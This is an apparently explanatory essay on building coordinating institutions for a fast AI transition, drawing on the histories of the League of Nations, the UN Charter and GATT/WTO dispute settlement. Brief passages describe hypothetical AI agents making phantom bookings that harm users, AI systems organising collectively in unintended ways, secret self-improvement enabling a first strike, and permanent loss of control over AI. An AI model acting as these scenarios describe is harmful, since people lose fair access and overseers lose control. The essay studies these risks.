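# Trial and error or success at the first attempt: building institutions for coordination during a fast AI transition

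## What it means for an institution to learn from failure

States and companies with differing interests often need to make and keep agreements. They do so through coordinating institutions, which are standing sets of rules and bodies such as the United Nations, the World Trade Organization, or the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Few such bodies began in their current form. The United Nations replaced the League of Nations, which had failed to prevent the Second World War, and governments spent decades amending the trade rules that the World Trade Organization now administers.

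People who propose international rules for artificial intelligence draw on this history, but they may have less time than the founders of those bodies had. The leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they are right, a fast AI transition may follow, in which AI systems doing research compress decades of technological change into a few years.

Much work on AI safety aims at alignment, which means building systems that do what their developers or operators want. Even if that work succeeds, rival operators will still have to deal with one another. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges compares their position to the Cuban Missile Crisis. The American and Soviet governments both regarded all-out nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, so in a loose sense both were "aligned" with human values, but they came to the brink of it because they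 could not easily strike a bargain. Two AI systems could likewise come to the brink of catastrophe even if each did what its operator wanted.

Greater intelligence does not obviously help parties coordinate. Torges illustrates this with a game in which two friends would rather attend either of two concerts together than go alone, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. They can still end up at different concerts. Bargaining over territory is similar, because the parties would all prefer many possible agreements to war but rank those agreements differently. They cannot simply adopt a fair procedure for choosing, since each procedure favours somebody and they would have to bargain over that as well. Torges allows that very capable systems might reason their way to shared principles, but sees no guarantee that training will produce such systems.

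Things can also go wrong without a dispute. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical Friday evening in 2027 when competing booking systems make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' own systems overbook in response, and pricing software raises prices to match the apparent demand. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, though every system has done its job. The mechanism has some precedent, since pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without explicit communication.

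AI companies already face a coordination problem among themselves. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the companies that build the most advanced models signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. They wrote that competition presses every company and country not to slow down alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) sorts the remedies by how many parties each one needs. Amodei's company, Anthropic, could admit outside evaluators on its own, but common safety standards and speed limits would need the cooperation of other companies, and a global arrangement would need that of rival governments. Anthropic has since gone a little further alone. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that the company's next model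 will be delayed, even though American competitors are rarely more than a few months apart.

There is some willingness to slow AI development. An article on the legal site Lawfare cites a leading developer's public statement that it would expect to slow or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did so too. But the companies have no arrangement for checking on one another, and doubts about antitrust law discourage them from building one. The obstacles between governments are larger. According to Chatham House, the London policy institute, the United States prefers to shield its industry from regulation, and China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

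### Attempts, failures and lock-in

The economist Douglass North defined institutions as constraints people devise to structure their dealings with each other, including formal rules, informal norms and the means of enforcing both. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) uses this definition and adds that institutions redirect self-interest instead of suppressing it. Under a good contract, for example, selfish parties keep the agreement because cheating would leave them worse off.

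Institutions that coordinate states have to manage this with no higher authority to impose the contract. Trivedi and colleagues observe that such an arrangement works only while the parties accept it; once they see it as illegitimate, they evade it or leave. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* adds that the parties need a good picture of the world, an understanding of their own interests, an ability to bargain, and grounds for trusting that others will keep their word. Designers also have trouble predicting how people will respond to a new rule, and the same difficulty arises with populations of AI agents. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) points out that formal rules may lead these agents to organise collectively in ways nobody intended. It is therefore hard to design an institution that works well from its first day.

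A revision cycle is the sequence of trying a rule, seeing it fail, agreeing on a change and putting it into force. Its length is the time between one version taking effect and the next. Suppose a city adopts a building code in 2010, a fire exposes a flaw in it in 2014, and the council votes in 2016 for a new code, which takes effect in 2017. The cycle lasts seven years, and nobody knows about the flaw for the first four.

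A first attempt is the version of an institution in force when a decisive test comes, even if there were earlier drafts. If a school has rewritten its evacuation plan five times but has never had a fire, the plan it uses in its first fire is still a first attempt.

Most failures leave people able to try again, but an irrecoverable failure destroys that ability, through extinction, permanent loss of control (over AI systems, for instance) or a permanent seizure of power. The idea owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* separates endurable harms from terminal ones. Even a world war fought with conventional weapons counts as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom writes that "there is no opportunity to learn from errors" with risks that would end or permanently cripple human civilisation.

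*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an essay on an online forum, sketches how rival operators with perfectly obedient AI systems might arrive at such a failure. If those systems can improve themselves in secret and the first to attack probably wins, the operators are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by attacking, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody attacked. People who play that game repeatedly can punish and forgive, but the essay's version is played only once. The essay acknowledges that humanity has so far survived the nuclear standoff, which is fairly similar, though with only nine nuclear states.

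Lock-in means that an arrangement can no longer be changed, even by people who see that it is bad. Some writers use the word more broadly. *what is lock in*, which compares definitions, includes one that counts any feature of the world as locked in if it will very probably persist for a very long time. That would cover a good constitution that everyone is free to amend but nobody wants to. For learning, the important point is that people are not free to change the arrangement. Lock-in can also happen without a disaster. Trivedi and colleagues name network effects, dependence on shared infrastructure and habit as forces that can keep a society in a poor arrangement it has slipped into.

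### Four conditions for learning from failure

An institution learns, only in a figurative sense, when people notice that a rule has failed and replace it with a better one. For that to happen, the error must be visible, the parties must survive it, someone must have the authority and the will to change the rule, and the change must come before the next test.

Some errors in the use of AI could do damage for years before anyone notices them. Trivedi and colleagues describe hospitals where junior radiologists train on an AI system's annotations and senior ones lose practice at reading scans unaided. The doctors confirm the system's suggestions and the system learns from their confirmations, so the mistakes they share become harder to catch. Even when a harm is visible, people have to explain it before they can fix the rule behind it. In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*,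 which concerns AI in robots and other machines, Liu (2026) divides the public reaction into observing effects, interpreting them and responding, and argues that all three move much more slowly than deployment.

The most obvious condition is survival. Bostrom's chart of risks uses a stolen car as an example of a personal harm that people can recover from, and death as an example of one they can't. The car's owner can fit a better lock to the next one. Members of an institution survive a failure, in the relevant sense, if they still exist and are still free to negotiate. Whether they do may depend on things outside the institution. Rich countries have often let pollution grow and used regulation to reduce it later, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* cautions that this pattern counts as a success only if nature is resilient enough not to collapse in the meantime.

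Everyone in a block of flats may know that the fire door jams, but it will go on jamming if repairs need every owner's consent and one owner refuses to pay. The owners lack what *Social Control of Technological Risks* calls "control capacity", which includes legal authority, technical and administrative competence, and the ability to build political support. In world politics it can be unclear who the owners are. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) reviews a book on AI governance by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, finds the word "we" in it more than 400 times, and objects that no such "we" exists. States control markets, infrastructure and strategic supplies, a few companies decide what to build and when to release it, and neither group has much incentive to use its power for a common end.

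The last condition is that the new rule must take effect before the next comparable test. If a city rewrites its building code after a fire, but another fire breaks out before owners have to comply, the new code does not protect the people in the second building. A ten-year delay between the failure and the new rule taking effect does no harm when tests come thirty years apart, but it is far too long when they come every two years. Trivedi and colleagues roughly estimate the mismatch for AI, where developers can change a model within days while new laws, skills and working routines take weeks, months or years.

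Meeting all four conditions makes correction possible, but the new rule may still be worse than the old one. Torges thinks that two AI developers whose early systems clash could arrive at compatible ones by trial and error, provided they get several rounds and usable feedback. But parties who expect many rounds also have a reason to hold out, since refusing to agree now may win them better terms later.

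### The Collingridge dilemma

Two of the conditions conflict. Waiting makes errors easier to see, but it usually makes them slower and more expensive to correct. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described this tension, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025), and that by the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive and slow.

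Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 governments could easily have altered its design and use, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution, the problems with leaded petrol or the effects on social life. Decades later these effects were well known, but other technologies had developed around the car, so changing it meant changing them too. People also had an interest in keeping it as it was.

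*Social Control of Technological Risks* credits the industrial democracies with remarkable success against many environmental and safety hazards. This record does not fit a literal reading of the dilemma, which would make control of any technology hopeless. In the successful cases, the technology was often new but the danger came from familiar substances, whose behaviour scientists could predict before any harm occurred. Control has been harder where the causal mechanism is new, where the risk depends on how people and governments react, or where the technology is a diffuse and loosely defined set of capabilities. AI seems to fit at least the last two.

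In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) likewise treats foresight as a matter of degree, arguing that people in 1990 could predict the consequences of the electric car far better than people in 1908 could predict those of the petrol car.

Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable either. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and that the harm it does is small and quick to remove. This test comes close to the conditions of visibility, survival and timing. It covers authority and will less well, because Collingridge pictured a single controller, whereas many parties control a coordinating institution. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but neglect the remedies, which include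 keeping several technical options open and relying on many small units instead of a few very large ones.

Croy objects to the advice because flexibility costs money and nobody can tell early on how much of it to pay for. In 1908 there was no way to monitor air pollution, so nobody could have estimated what monitoring would cost or save. Treaty-makers face the same problem whenever they pay for inspectors or review conferences before they know what will go wrong.

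### Revision, replacement and copying

People can get a better institution in three ways, and an institution's history usually mixes them. One is revision, in which they keep the institution and change a rule. Chesterman mentions maritime law, which long defined a ship as a manned vessel and needs amending before crewless ships can sail under it.

Replacement means giving up on an institution and founding another to do its work, as governments did with the League of Nations. It permits larger changes but tends to need a shock. Chesterman thinks major change in global institutions requires a crisis, and the League and the United Nations were each founded after a world war. Replacement is therefore of little use if the crisis is a catastrophe the world cannot recover from.

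Copying means taking a design that has worked elsewhere. Proposals for a world AI body often start from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the European physics laboratory CERN or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. Amodei's embedded evaluators have a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's own staff. Copying lets people learn from others' failures without having to fail themselves. But the copy is still a first attempt in its new setting, and that setting may have little in common with the original one. Maas, in a passage that Chesterman quotes, faults responses to new technology for resting on "shallow analogies to past technologies or legacy institutions".

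This raises the questions of whether the time for revision is disappearing with AI and, if so, whether design can replace it. Maas warns that there may not be many more chances to get AI governance right. Negotiators can write review dates, expiry clauses and adjustable limits into an agreement from the start, as supporters of provisional, "experimentalist" rules recommend, and they can rehearse a crisis before a real one comes. How far these measures can replace slow correction depends on how institutions learned in the past.

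## From the League of Nations to the United Nations: redesign after a world war

The victors of the First World War founded the League of Nations to prevent another. Its founding treaty, the *Covenant of the League of Nations*, was the first part of the Treaty of Versailles and took effect in January 1920. Many of the founders thought governments had stumbled into war in 1914. White (2020) reports in *From Covenant to Charter* that the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, believed such a treaty would have prevented the war, because leaders would have had to discuss their differences first.

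The Covenant therefore worked mainly by delaying war. Members promised to take any dangerous dispute to arbitrators, a court or the League's Council, and not to fight until three months after the ruling or report. The Council had six months to report, so a government that kept its word might wait nine months. After that it could lawfully go to war in some cases, such as when the Council's members could not agree on a report.

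Under Article 5, decisions of the Council and of the Assembly, where every member sat, normally needed the agreement of everyone present. Any state present could therefore usually block a decision, but White points out that the drafters made exceptions. When the Council reported on a dispute under Article 15, the parties' votes did not count. Article 11, the general clause for emergencies, had no such exception.

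Under Article 16, members committed to immediately cutting off all trade, finance and personal contact with any member that went to war in breach of its promises. The Council could only recommend military action, and each government judged for itself whether a breach had occurred.

Even this was more than many members wanted. In 1921 the Assembly voted for changes that, according to *Proposed Amendments to the Covenant of the League of Nations*, "practically" rewrote Article 16 and removed the members' promise to support one another against an aggressor. The rewritten article never took effect. *The League Covenant and the UN Charter* (Dorn 2008) lists the amendments that did, between 1924 and 1926, which concerned the budget, elections to the Council and references to the new world court. Every government on the Council and a majority of all members had to ratify an amendment, so even these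 small changes took three to five years. The Covenant was still a first attempt when Japan tested it in 1931, because no earlier version had faced a comparable test.

The United States never joined the League. President Woodrow Wilson had reopened the draft in March 1919 to win over Congress, adding a right to withdraw and a protection for domestic affairs, but the Senate refused to ratify the treaty. Any boycott the League organised would leave the world's largest economy free to trade with the aggressor.

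The League was still useful. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, the historian Nicholas Mulder credits threats of sanctions with defusing a number of crises in the 1920s. Japan and Italy were harder cases because both were great powers with permanent seats on the Council.

### Manchuria, 1931–1933

On the night of 18 September 1931, Japanese troops attacked Chinese forces at Mukden in Manchuria, the north-eastern region of China where Japan held a railway zone. The Japanese army said its patrol had come under fire after an explosion. China appealed to the League Council under Article 11 three days later, and by the end of the month Japan had promised to withdraw its troops to the zone as soon as its citizens were safe.

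When the troops stayed, the Council drafted a firmer text, which the US Office of the Historian reprints as *Resolution Voted Upon by the Council of the League of Nations* (1931). It called on Japan to complete the withdrawal by 16 November. Japan alone voted against it on 24 October. Seán Lester, the Irish delegate, explained in a secret report to Dublin, the *Letter from Seán Lester to Joseph P. Walshe* (1931), that the resolution did not bind the parties because Article 11 required unanimity. The voting rule failed because it let a party to a dispute block the decision about it.

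This was hard to see at the time. The Council's president announced that members had adopted the text "unanimously except for one vote", and the Assembly did not make the text's real status plain until 1933, according to *The Report of the Assembly of the League of Nations* (1933). Lester thought that Japan had suffered a heavy moral defeat and that the League, by preventing war, could already claim "a substantial success".

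Article 15 of the Covenant already offered a way round the obstacle, since Japan's vote would not count under it. China invoked the article in January 1932, but by then the Council had opted for an inquiry under Lord Lytton, a British peer. According to *The League of Nations Starts Its Conciliation Machinery*, the Council appointed the commission in December 1931 to inform the League, but gave it no power to settle the dispute. The commission set off in February, and its report came out in October 1932, after Japanese forces had taken several more cities. *After the Enquiry* describes a split among the members. Smaller states such as Sweden and Ireland wanted a swift decision against Japan, while Britain and France tried to talk Japan into concessions.

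On 24 February 1933 the Assembly adopted a report that blamed Japan and recommended withdrawal. The vote was 42 to 1, with Siam abstaining. Japan's vote did not count, so the report passed, and the Japanese delegation walked out.

No voting rule now blocked the members, but they did not impose sanctions. They instead appointed a committee to follow the situation, in the *Resolution Adopted by the Assembly of the League of Nations* (1933). The American reply, printed with the *League of Nations Assembly Report on the Sino-Japanese Dispute* (1933), expressed general agreement and offered the committee a non-voting representative. Japanese troops occupied another Chinese province within weeks. A valid vote in 1931 probably would not have changed Japan's behavior either, given how little the members did after a valid vote in 1933.

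### Ethiopia, 1935–1936

Within days of Italy's invasion of Ethiopia on 3 October 1935, the League's Council found that Italy had gone to war in breach of the Covenant. *Procedure for Applying Sanctions* (1936) confirms that the votes of the parties to the dispute did not count towards unanimity, so Italy could not use its permanent seat to block the finding. On 11 October, delegates from 52 states met to coordinate sanctions.

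League members banned arms sales to Italy, cut off its credit and stopped buying its exports. Article 16 required them to end all trade, but they left out steel, copper, cotton and oil. Winston Churchill, quoted in *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia*, remarked that they had strictly forbidden the sale of aluminium to Italy, which was almost the only metal Italy had to spare. Strang (2024), in *Collective failure*, estimates that the boycott would have needed roughly a year to exhaust Italy's foreign currency. Italian troops took seven months to reach the Ethiopian capital, which fell on 5 May 1936, according to a book review on the history site Bunk. The League lifted its sanctions that July.

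Strang gives several reasons why the sanctions left out oil. British ministers had backed sanctions because voters wanted them and an election was close, but they wanted above all to avoid war with Italy. The French government wanted to keep its informal military alliance with Rome. The United States produced two-thirds of the world's oil, but its neutrality laws prevented President Roosevelt from imposing an embargo, and American shipments to Italy rose fivefold.

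*The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2000) concludes from data on Italian industry that a coal embargo would have failed as long as Germany kept supplying Italy, but that an oil embargo could have succeeded if the United States had merely held its exports at peacetime levels. Strang is more pessimistic, because American companies were selling far more than that. On both accounts, the outcome depended on the United States, which was outside the League. Mussolini seems to have feared an oil embargo. A CIA-published review of Mulder's book mentions his later relief that oil sanctions never came.

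This failure happened because Britain and France lacked the will to risk a war. The unanimity rule does not explain it, nor does the wording of Article 16, which required governments to do far more than they did. The American absence is a different kind of problem, because the members could not have solved it by redrafting the Covenant. Sanctions failed to save hundreds of thousands of Ethiopian lives, and they broke up the front that Britain, France and Italy had formed against Hitler. Strang considers the episode a proximate cause of the Second World War.

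### The price of the redesign

Estimates of the deaths in the Second World War range from about 50 million to more than 80 million. The Charter of the United Nations took effect on 24 October 1945, nearly 26 years after the Covenant and 14 years after the vote on Manchuria. Drafting took little of that time. American, Soviet, British and Chinese officials wrote the first proposals at Dumbarton Oaks, in Washington, in 1944. The Yalta conference refined the voting rules in February 1945, and delegates in San Francisco finished the text between April and June. The main obstacle over the 26 years was that governments would not accept a stronger body until the war changed their minds and military defeat removed the strongest opponents. President Truman told the closing session in San Francisco that if the Charter had existed a few years earlier, along with the will to use it, "millions now dead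 would be alive".

The Second World War was terrible, but it was endurable in Bostrom's sense, because enough people and governments survived to meet and found the United Nations. Anyone who expects a crisis to produce agreements on AI is also assuming that enough people and governments will survive it to negotiate them.

The survivors still had to work out why the League had failed, and White shows how much they disagreed. The jurist Hans Kelsen blamed the League's drafters for putting a political council, rather than a court, at its centre. The American lawyer Charles Fenwick thought the League had too little unity to overcome the rivalry of the great powers. The UN Charter's drafters were closer to Fenwick. They saw German and Japanese aggression as planned, and wanted a body that could respond to such aggression with immediate force.

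Dorn prints the two treaties side by side. These are the main differences in how they treat peace and security:

| Matter | Covenant | Charter |
|---|---|---|
| Use of force | Members may go to war after a delay, in some cases | Members renounce the threat or use of force, but keep a right of self-defence |
| Sanctions | Each government judges whether a breach has occurred | The Security Council decides, and all members must comply |
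| Military action | The Council recommends it | The Security Council can take it, with forces that members supply |
| Votes needed | All members present, but parties to a dispute do not count under Article 15 | A set majority that includes all five permanent members; parties abstain only on peaceful settlement |
| Meetings | At least once a year | The Security Council must be able to function continuously |
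| Leaving | Two years' notice | No provision |

Most of these changes address a known weakness of the League. In 1935 each government could decide for itself how far to join in sanctions, whereas a decision of the Security Council binds every member. The Soviet delegate in San Francisco wanted the Council's action to be "fast and effective", and recalled how suddenly the enemy had struck in the war. Under Article 43, one of the boldest provisions, members were to sign agreements placing troops at the Council's disposal. None ever has, so the Council has had to rely on willing governments.

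The veto is harder to defend as a lesson from the 1930s. Under the Charter's voting rule, Japan, as a permanent member, could have blocked the Council in 1931 just as it did under the Covenant, and Italy could have vetoed the sanctions of 1935, which it had no power to do in the League. Parties to a dispute must abstain when the Security Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but White observes that permanent members have largely escaped even this duty, because the Council decides whether a dispute exists and who the parties are. According to White, the political scientist Leland Goodrich admitted in 1947 that the UN would have been no better than the League at preventing the Second World War.

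The drafters accepted this because they did not believe any organisation could coerce a great power without a major war. An organisation also could not act effectively against anyone else if the great powers stayed outside it. Japan, Germany and Italy had all left the League, and the United States had never joined. The smaller states agreed reluctantly. In May 1945 the *New York Times* wrote that they were accepting "virtual world dictatorship by the great powers" in return for a world organisation in which they would have some standing.

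White's larger criticism is that each treaty was designed for the previous war. The League's founders prepared for blunders like those of 1914, but the League faced deliberate aggression. The UN's founders prepared for a revived Germany or Japan and assumed that the wartime allies would stay united. Within a few years, the most likely opponents in a major war were former allies that both held vetoes. The British lawyer James Brierly had warned in 1946 that the opposition of a single great power could jam the new system. He thought that its designers had not looked deeply enough into why the League failed.

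White argues that the Covenant had more potential than the Charter to keep peace through law. The League's ability to condemn a great power over that power's objection supports this in principle, but neither Japan nor Italy withdrew its troops when the League condemned them.

### What passed to the new organisation

The League's other work had gone better. Its members had promised to cooperate on labour conditions, disease, the drug trade and the traffic in women and children, and Fenwick judged in 1936 that the failure over security had left its social and economic activities largely unharmed. The International Labour Organization, which received about 29 per cent of the League's budget for 1922 according to *Proposed Amendments*, survived the war and became a specialised agency of the UN in 1946. The World Health Organization took over the League's health work in 1948. The UN's Economic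 and Social Council grew out of a plan that a League committee had drawn up in 1939. In its 1946 pamphlet *Building a Workable Peace*, the American Historical Association expected most of the older international unions to continue under the council's general direction.

Some officials also moved to the new secretariat. The League's staff had worked out in practice the principle that international officials take no instructions from their own governments, and the Charter made it explicit. Lester, who had reported on Manchuria as a delegate, became the League's last secretary-general and handed over its property.

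Few people advertised the links between the League and the UN. Goodrich (1947), in *From League of Nations to United Nations*, describes the transfer of August 1946 as a simple ceremony that hardly anyone outside Geneva noticed. People at the UN preferred to treat the League as a failure and their own organisation as unique, partly because they feared that talk of continuity would arouse old hostilities. Although the UN legally replaced the League, much of its daily work was a revised version of the League's. Its founders could keep what had worked because the agencies, the records and many of the experts had survived.

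### The Charter's amendment record

Truman predicted that later generations would expand and improve the Charter, as Americans had done with their own constitution. Governments have amended it only three times. The 1965 amendments enlarged the Security Council from 11 members to 15, raised the number of votes it needs for a decision from seven to nine, and enlarged the Economic and Social Council. A 1968 amendment adjusted a voting figure in Article 109, and a 1973 amendment enlarged the Economic and Social Council again. None of the amendments changed the veto or the Security Council's powers.

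The reason is Article 108, which requires an amendment to win the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly and be ratified by two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Each of the five can therefore block any change to its own privileges indefinitely. The Covenant had a similar obstacle, since every government on the League's Council had to ratify an amendment.

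In San Francisco the smaller states won an apparent remedy in Article 109. If no conference to review the Charter had been called within ten years, the question would go automatically onto the Assembly's agenda, and no permanent member could veto the calling of a conference. When the question came up in 1955, the Assembly decided in principle to hold a conference at a suitable time and set up a committee to choose one. The committee kept postponing the choice, and the conference has never met, although the 1968 amendment updated its voting rule. The scheduled review forced governments to discuss revision, but any change would still have needed the consent of all five permanent members, and governments that preferred to wait faced no consequences.

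Members have changed the Charter more by practice than by amendment. They do not count a permanent member's abstention as a veto, although Article 27 calls for the "concurring votes" of all five. They also invented peacekeeping forces, which the Charter does not mention. Trygve Lie, the first UN secretary-general, fairly described the Charter as a "living instrument" in his foreword to Ross's *Constitution of the United Nations* (1950). Informal revision is much quicker than ratifying an amendment, but it cannot remove a power that a permanent member wants to keep.

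### Why the UN has lasted

The UN has survived about three times as long as the League did. That may not show that its founders learned from their predecessors' mistakes, since historians choose the case partly because it survived. White instead attributes its survival to power. The total defeat of Germany and Japan made nearly universal membership possible, and the Charter gave the strongest states privileges worth keeping. The historian Mark Mazower, whom White quotes, goes further and regards its language of freedom and rights as a cover for rule by the great powers.

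Learning and power partly overlap as explanations. If the League's history taught the drafters to keep the great powers inside, then the veto was a lesson learned. No permanent member has ever left the UN. In January 1950 the Soviet Union began boycotting the Security Council over China's seat. That June its absence allowed the Council to recommend military help for South Korea, and in August the Soviet delegate came back. Members evidently thought the veto worth using. But the great powers had also taken permanent seats in the League, before there was any failure to learn from, so they would probably have demanded privileges in 1945 anyway.

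The French political thinker Raymond Aron doubted that the rules mattered much. In *Limits to the Powers of the United Nations* (1954), he wrote that blaming the veto for the UN's weakness was "to take the effect for the cause", since legal texts could not change how states behave. The Ethiopian case supports his view, because the League's rules worked but member governments failed to act. But rules that cannot make states act can still affect whether they stay in an organisation.

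Nuclear deterrence is the main rival explanation for the absence of another world war. Once both superpowers had nuclear weapons, they had a strong reason to avoid fighting each other, whatever the Charter contained. The drafters cannot have planned for this, because delegates signed the Charter on 26 June 1945, three weeks before the first nuclear test.

These causes are impossible to separate cleanly because American membership, the veto and nuclear weapons all arrived within a few months of one another. Learning from the League probably helps explain why the UN has kept its members. It explains the peace between the great powers much less well, because the Security Council cannot act against any of the five states most likely to start a world war.

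## From GATT to the WTO: decades of revision, then deadlock

After the Second World War, governments also planned a permanent organisation for world trade, the International Trade Organization (ITO), and negotiated its charter between 1946 and 1948. The US Congress resisted the charter, and governments gave up on it in 1950. That left them with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a temporary treaty they had expected the ITO to absorb.

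GATT took effect on 1 January 1948 under a Protocol of Provisional Application. Governments bound themselves only as far as their existing laws allowed, which helped them avoid the kind of ratification fight that killed the ITO. The temporary treaty governed world trade for 47 years, until the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced it in 1995. Over that period its members changed their procedure for settling disputes five times, but they have not managed to change it since.

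The procedure matters because trade agreements are easy to cheat on. Members of GATT cut tariffs in return for cuts by others, and promised not to discriminate between foreign suppliers. But Zimmermann (2006) explains in *Negotiating the review of the WTO Dispute Settlement Understanding* that a government can please its exporters by opening markets abroad and please its threatened industries by keeping its own market closed. No international police force can stop it, so the main sanction is retaliation, in which the injured country raises tariffs on the offender's goods. Members therefore need a way to establish who broke the rules before anyone retaliates.

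The ITO's charter had an elaborate system for settling disputes. A complaint could go from talks between the two governments to the organisation's board, then to a conference of all members, and on legal questions to the International Court of Justice. GATT had two short articles on disputes. Under Article XXIII, a member could complain that another's conduct had "nullified or impaired" a benefit it expected from the agreement. The members together would investigate, give a ruling and, in serious cases, permit retaliation. The treaty left the details open, so members worked them out as disputes arose.

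### Three procedures in four years

In an early dispute in 1948, the Dutch delegation asked the chairman of the members' meeting whether GATT's ban on discrimination covered consular taxes such as Cuba's. He ruled on the spot that it did, and Cuba later reported that it had removed the discriminatory tax. The ruling had authority because delegates respected the chairman personally, which was a fragile basis for a legal system. At their next session, later that year, members began sending complaints to working parties instead.

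A working party was a small negotiating group that included both sides of the dispute and neutral countries. It could study a case in depth, but the two sides could go on disagreeing. In a case about Brazilian taxes, the report listed the opposing arguments on the points still in dispute. In another case, Chile complained about an Australian subsidy, and the three neutral members decided that Chile was right. Australia then lobbied other governments to reject the report. The governments approved it only after other delegates had campaigned against letting politics override a legal finding.

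In 1952 the chairman suggested sending several disputes to a single group, and within days delegates were calling it a "panel". Neither the disputing parties nor any of the major powers sat on it, and it drafted its report without the parties present. From 1953 all panellists served as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. In about four years, GATT's members had moved from a chairman's ruling to something like a court, without amending the treaty.

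The early panels wrote vague rulings, but this did little harm. Hudec (1999), in *The New WTO Dispute Settlement Procedure*, describes the GATT of the 1950s as a small club of officials who had worked together since the ITO negotiations and knew what they had meant by the rules. Once members had approved a ruling, the losing government almost always complied. By Hudec's account, members authorised retaliation only once in GATT's history, by the Netherlands against the United States, and the Dutch never used it.

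Governments wanted to limit the use of these new panels. In 1955 Denmark proposed using them for other matters, such as the import restrictions that countries adopt when they run short of foreign currency, but most members refused.

### The lapse of the 1960s

Members had brought 53 complaints by the end of 1959, but then they almost stopped. According to Zimmermann, nobody filed a formal complaint between mid-1963 and 1969. The WTO secretariat later searched the archives and found cases that earlier researchers had missed, including one that Malawi brought in 1966. Even so, the WTO's *GATT disputes* counts only six for 1965 to 1969, compared with 28 for 1955 to 1959.

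GATT's membership had changed while its procedure stayed almost the same. Six European countries that generally obeyed the rules now acted together as the European Community, which wanted freedom to protect its farmers and favour former colonies. The number of developing countries in GATT more than tripled, and they wanted stricter enforcement against rich countries and more freedom for themselves. Uruguay filed a complaint listing 562 trade restrictions in 15 developed countries, in effect asking GATT to act as a public prosecutor. The panel declined, and rich countries came to regard lawsuits as hostile and unproductive.

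GATT members returned to the dispute procedure in the 1970s because they worried about trade barriers other than tariffs. Governments can control most such barriers only by writing general rules about what regulations are allowed, and somebody then has to interpret the rules. The United States pressed for a stronger procedure, including an automatic right to a panel. Japan and the European Community opposed any major change. The Understanding that members adopted in November 1979 mostly wrote down what panels already did and added some timetables. It came 27 years after the first panel and 16 years after complaints had almost stopped.

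### The veto and the bargain that removed it

GATT's members still took every decision by consensus, so any member could block one. An accused government could block the creation of a panel, the adoption of the panel's report, and any retaliation.

The system nevertheless did well in the 1980s. Hudec counts some 115 disputes in that decade and judges that members successfully resolved more than 80 per cent. After several poor rulings around 1980, the GATT secretariat persuaded governments to let it hire lawyers. Rulings then improved, which encouraged governments to bring harder cases. Accused governments usually cooperated, because members broadly agreed that everyone deserved an impartial hearing. They felt pressure to comply even with rulings they had blocked.

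Harder cases also produced more failures. A dispute over American tax breaks for exporters lasted from 1972 to 1984, and in 1997 the European Community filed a new complaint about the law that had replaced them.

In December 1988, midway through the Uruguay Round of trade negotiations, ministers agreed on several improvements. GATT (1989) set them out in a decision of 12 April. A complainant would get its panel by the second meeting at which it asked for one, unless the members decided otherwise, and the panel would normally report within six months. The changes applied on a trial basis from 1 May 1989 until the end of the Round, and members had to decide by then whether to adopt them. The losing party kept its veto over the report. According to Hudec, governments chose this deliberately because they believed the procedure worked better when defendants took part voluntarily.

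They soon changed their minds. In 1988 the US Congress had strengthened Section 301, a law that calls for trade sanctions against countries that the United States itself judges to be breaking the rules or treating its trade unreasonably. When other governments protested, American officials replied that GATT was too slow and too weak to protect US interests, particularly because of the veto. The two sides agreed that the United States would accept a legal duty to take its complaints through the common procedure, and that everyone would give up the power to block rulings.

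According to Hudec, the outline of this deal emerged within a year of the ministers' decision to keep the veto, but the deal took longer to complete. Zimmermann records that the European Community was still defending the consensus rule in the talks of 1989 and 1990, and that negotiators reached agreement in December 1991.

Hudec sees no sign that governments had become more willing to obey rulings. A breakdown was almost certain if the United States carried out its threats, so they accepted the new procedure, which risked a breakdown later if it demanded more than they could deliver. Hudec compares them to a condemned prisoner who wins a six-month reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to talk.

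While they waited for the new rules, losing parties often used the veto that the old ones gave them. By Hudec's provisional count, members failed to adopt 12 of the last 29 GATT rulings, including six of the final nine. Hudec calls these "free" vetoes, because the system they damaged was about to disappear. Over GATT's whole history, the WTO secretariat counts 316 disputes and 136 reports, of which members adopted 96. That is a lower rate than Hudec's 80 per cent for the 1980s, but many disputes never reached a report, and governments settled 54 by agreement.

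### The reversed consensus in a current dispute

A dispute from November 2026 shows how the old and new rules differ. The United States has imposed an extra 25 per cent duty on Brazilian products, with some exemptions, and another of 12.5 per cent after an investigation into forced labour. Brazil argues that these duties break WTO rules. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), the two governments held talks in September without success. Brazil asked for a panel on 24 November, and the United States objected.

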